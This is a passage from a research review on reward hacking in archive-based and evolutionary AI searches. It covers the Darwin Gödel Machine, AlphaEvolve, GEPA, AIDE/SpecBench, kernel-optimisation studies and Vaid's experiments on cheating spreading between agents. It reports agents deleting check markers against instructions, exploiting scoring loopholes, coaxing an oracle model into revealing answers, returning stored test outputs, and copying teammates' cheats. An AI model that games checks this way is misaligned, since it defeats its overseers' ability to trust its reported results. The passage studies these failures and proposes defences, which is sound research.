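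Agent 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for instance by removing invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two changes in its lineage. One of them deleted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to find.

#### What the lineage record revealed

The archive records each new agent's parent and what changed. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* credits this record with letting the researchers catch the hack quickly. The change was easy to mistake for tidying up because it replaced the markers with a neater record of each call, and a comment in the code described it that way. The researchers could see from the edit how the agent had earned its score, but they could not have detected the hack from the score alone.

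Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they found that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. They don't report a fix that stopped it altogether. An obvious fix would be to add the markers from outside the agent's code, so that no agent could delete them.

The archive still held agent 96, so the researchers had a better agent to choose. Software that picked the highest score would have returned agent 114. Parent selection favors high scores less strongly, because an agent's chance of being chosen is roughly proportional to its score and falls as it gains offspring. With equal numbers of offspring, agent 114 would become a parent only about 1.2 times as often as agent 96. The exploit therefore couldn't quickly take over the archive, but every descendant of agent 114 would inherit the disabled check unless a later edit restored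 the markers.

### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The same kind of search also produced what Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in a blog post copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their checking code.

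#### A score better than the possible optimum

One problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can have for a given number of connections. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph of triangles against connections. The researchers joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the set by the area under those lines; a smaller area was better.

The points were valid, but the straight lines between them could pass through combinations that no network can have. The true limit is a series of arches, and a line between two points on the same arch passes below it. AlphaEvolve found points whose lines cut off as much of the arches as possible.

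Mathematicians already knew the optimal curve for this problem, so the researchers noticed when AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under that curve. They replaced the straight lines with a proven bound, which runs horizontally to the left of each point and with slope 3 to its right. The search then converged to the correct solution.

#### An oracle that gave away the answer

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for each function it identified correctly, but lost 1 unit each time it requested the function's value at a point and 10 units each time it sent a simple question to a language model that had the answer. The researchers had instructed this model never to reveal the whole function.

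Each program was tested on about a hundred functions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model to answer its questions. With the right wording, a question about whether the function was periodic sometimes led the model to state the function itself. The best programs came to specialise in extracting such replies. Testing on many functions was meant to prevent lucky wins, but it did not prevent this exploit, because the same trick was useful for all of them.

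The researchers restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no" and treated any other output as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, so the evolved programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

#### Smaller gaps in the scoring

Some of the other problems needed similar care.

| Problem | Weakness in the score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distances from it | Near-equality is easy to fake by moving points very close together or far apart | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
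| Cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | Require the contacts to fall inside a fixed cube |
| Covering an n × n grid with as few tiles as possible, leaving one gap in each row and column | The prompt asked for a method for every n, but the score used only perfect squares | None; the researchers left other sizes to a later experiment |

In the tiling problem, AlphaEvolve found optimal solutions for perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. The search optimized the score when the score and the instructions differed.

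In mathematics, unlike in most uses of this loop, people can sometimes prove that a result is right. Georgiev and colleagues proved several constructions correct, and in one case a second AI system turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. A scoring program is weaker protection than a proof. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), the released checkers for MathConstruct, a benchmark that asks for mathematical objects, accepted all 127 invalid constructions in one test.

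### GEPA and its front of prompts

*GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, evolves language model prompts rather than programs. It tries a prompt on a few examples. A language model then reads a record of what happened, including any comments from the evaluator, and rewrites the prompt. Promising versions join a pool of possible parents.

GEPA's Pareto front treats each training example as a separate objective, unlike the fronts in earlier sections, whose objectives are qualities such as helpfulness and safety. GEPA selects parents from the prompts that score best on at least one example, so a prompt that solves one difficult case can still be selected despite a low average score.

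Suppose there are three examples, and prompt H simply contains the answer to the first.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| H | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

H replaces A as the best prompt for the first example, so A stops being a parent even though it is much more useful than H. B still has the highest average score, so it is still chosen as the final prompt. But if H fooled the evaluator on all three examples, it would displace both A and B. Splitting a score by example therefore helps against a trick that works on only some examples, but not against a flaw that affects every example.

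Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer rollouts (complete attempts at a task). It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%. These gains in task scores are little evidence about reward hacking. GEPA also differs from GRPO in several ways at once, since it keeps many candidates, learns from written feedback and does not change the model's weights.

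A search that needs fewer attempts may have less opportunity to overfit the evaluator. A prompt is also easier to inspect than a change to billions of weights, so a reviewer could spot the answer inside H. There is little direct evidence on either point. The prompt-search experiment described earlier suggests that the result depends partly on which model writes the candidates.

### How often archive-based searches hack

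Weco AI has produced the most useful reward hacking rates so far, using AIDE, a search that keeps its candidate programs in a tree. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues measured hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

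Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE's tree search with two searches that followed a single chain of versions, one returning the last version and the other the best so far. With Claude Code as the agent, the difference was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. With Codex, AIDE did best on the hidden tests, but with OpenCode it had the largest difference. Keeping several branches therefore had no consistent effect, and they conclude that the choice of model mattered more.

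In one run, where the task was to write a C compiler, the search returned a hack even though its archive contained a good solution.

| Program in the same search tree | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A 7,900-line compiler | 53% | 43% |
| A 2,900-line table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected a program that only recognised the visible test inputs and returned prepared answers, even though its search tree already contained a working compiler. It did so because it ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests.

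#### Rates on GPU kernels

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same team, tested AIDE-style search on 43 kernel-writing tasks. The search tried to make each kernel faster when run alone, and the researchers then used the kernel in training a complete model. They counted an optimisation as a hack if it made the kernel faster alone but did not speed up training. By that measure, 73.8% of the optimisations were hacks. This figure includes kernels that were fast only in artificial conditions as well as deliberate-looking tricks, so it covers more than the optimisations that evaded a test.

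More searching made reward hacking worse. The share of tasks with an apparent speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Asking the model to review its own work for hacking lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two settings but had no useful effect in two others.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Their system, AIDE², evolved the search agent itself over 100 versions. Each agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but AIDE² chose which agents to keep by their scores on data hidden from the agents. The researchers then tested three of the agents on kernels, which had not been used in selection. The hacking rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run and 32% for the last. An agent that people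 had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

Hidden scores are a plausible reason for the drop, but no comparison run selected agents by visible scores. The later agent also searched differently, dividing its effort among several strategies instead of always improving the leading program. The test had only 38 cases, and the number of hacks fell from 21 to 12.

One accepted change fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever any test case failed. This was helpful, but an agent that can fix a scoring script can presumably also weaken it.

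#### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also produces kernel hacks. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a smaller model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. When every genuine attempt fails, a copy may be the only answer that earns a reward, so normalisation reinforces it strongly, as it did the short wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. A stronger model used a subtler hack, optimising simple operations and leaving the compute-intensive ones in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

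*Kevin* doesn't give a rate comparable to Weco AI's, and no published study appears to compare archive-based search and reinforcement learning on the same kernels with the same checker. Such a study would first need a better checker than the official one for KernelBench, the usual set of kernel tasks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a finding that the official checker misses 16.9% of known faults.

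The two methods may differ most on rare exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with faulty checkers, describes arithmetic experiments in which the damage from a fault depended on how often the model already triggered it and how much reward that earned. A fault triggered by the word "python" cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

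Search with an archive, like best-of-n selection, needs to find a rare exploit only once. Unlike best-of-n selection, it can also store the exploit as a parent for later programs. Even an exploit that works half the time can enter the archive if each program is tested only once. Reinforcement learning would have to reinforce the exploit over many updates. This suggests that archives are more vulnerable to rare exploits, but the claim needs to be tested experimentally.

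### Agents that copy one another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined what can happen when a language model in a team of agents sees a successful exploit. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code specially for the tests. An agent could fail the test, report the fault or cheat.

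In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. These figures come from several experiments with the same model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
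| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The label mattered, and agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. But rejected cheats also spread, perhaps because the record still showed working code that passed the faulty test. Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose instructions said that programs passing the visible tests were accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty.

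Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the previous programs of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. With warnings from honest agents, it reached only 12%. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

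The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

#### How closely this resembles an archive

When an archive puts high-scoring programs into a prompt, the model is in much the same position as Vaid's agents. The score works like the "accepted" label, and the code shows how to get a high score. One exploit could therefore lead the model to write similar ones in branches that didn't have it.

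The networks had no selection, since each of Vaid's agents kept its place whatever it submitted. In an archive, a high-scoring program is more likely to become a parent, so exploits should spread faster, at least until honest programs reach the same score. But an archive that discards rejected programs doesn't show them to the model again. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against cheating, which many evolutionary searches may lack, and the cheating usually didn't carry over to a new conversation. When fresh agents took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after an empty record.

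Vaid recommends labelling a program as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An archive could apply the same rule before letting a program become a parent. Removing cheating programs afterwards would be harder. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying the example word for word, so a search for identical code would miss the new versions. A record of parents could also miss them if the idea came from another program in the prompt, so the archive would have to log every program in each prompt.
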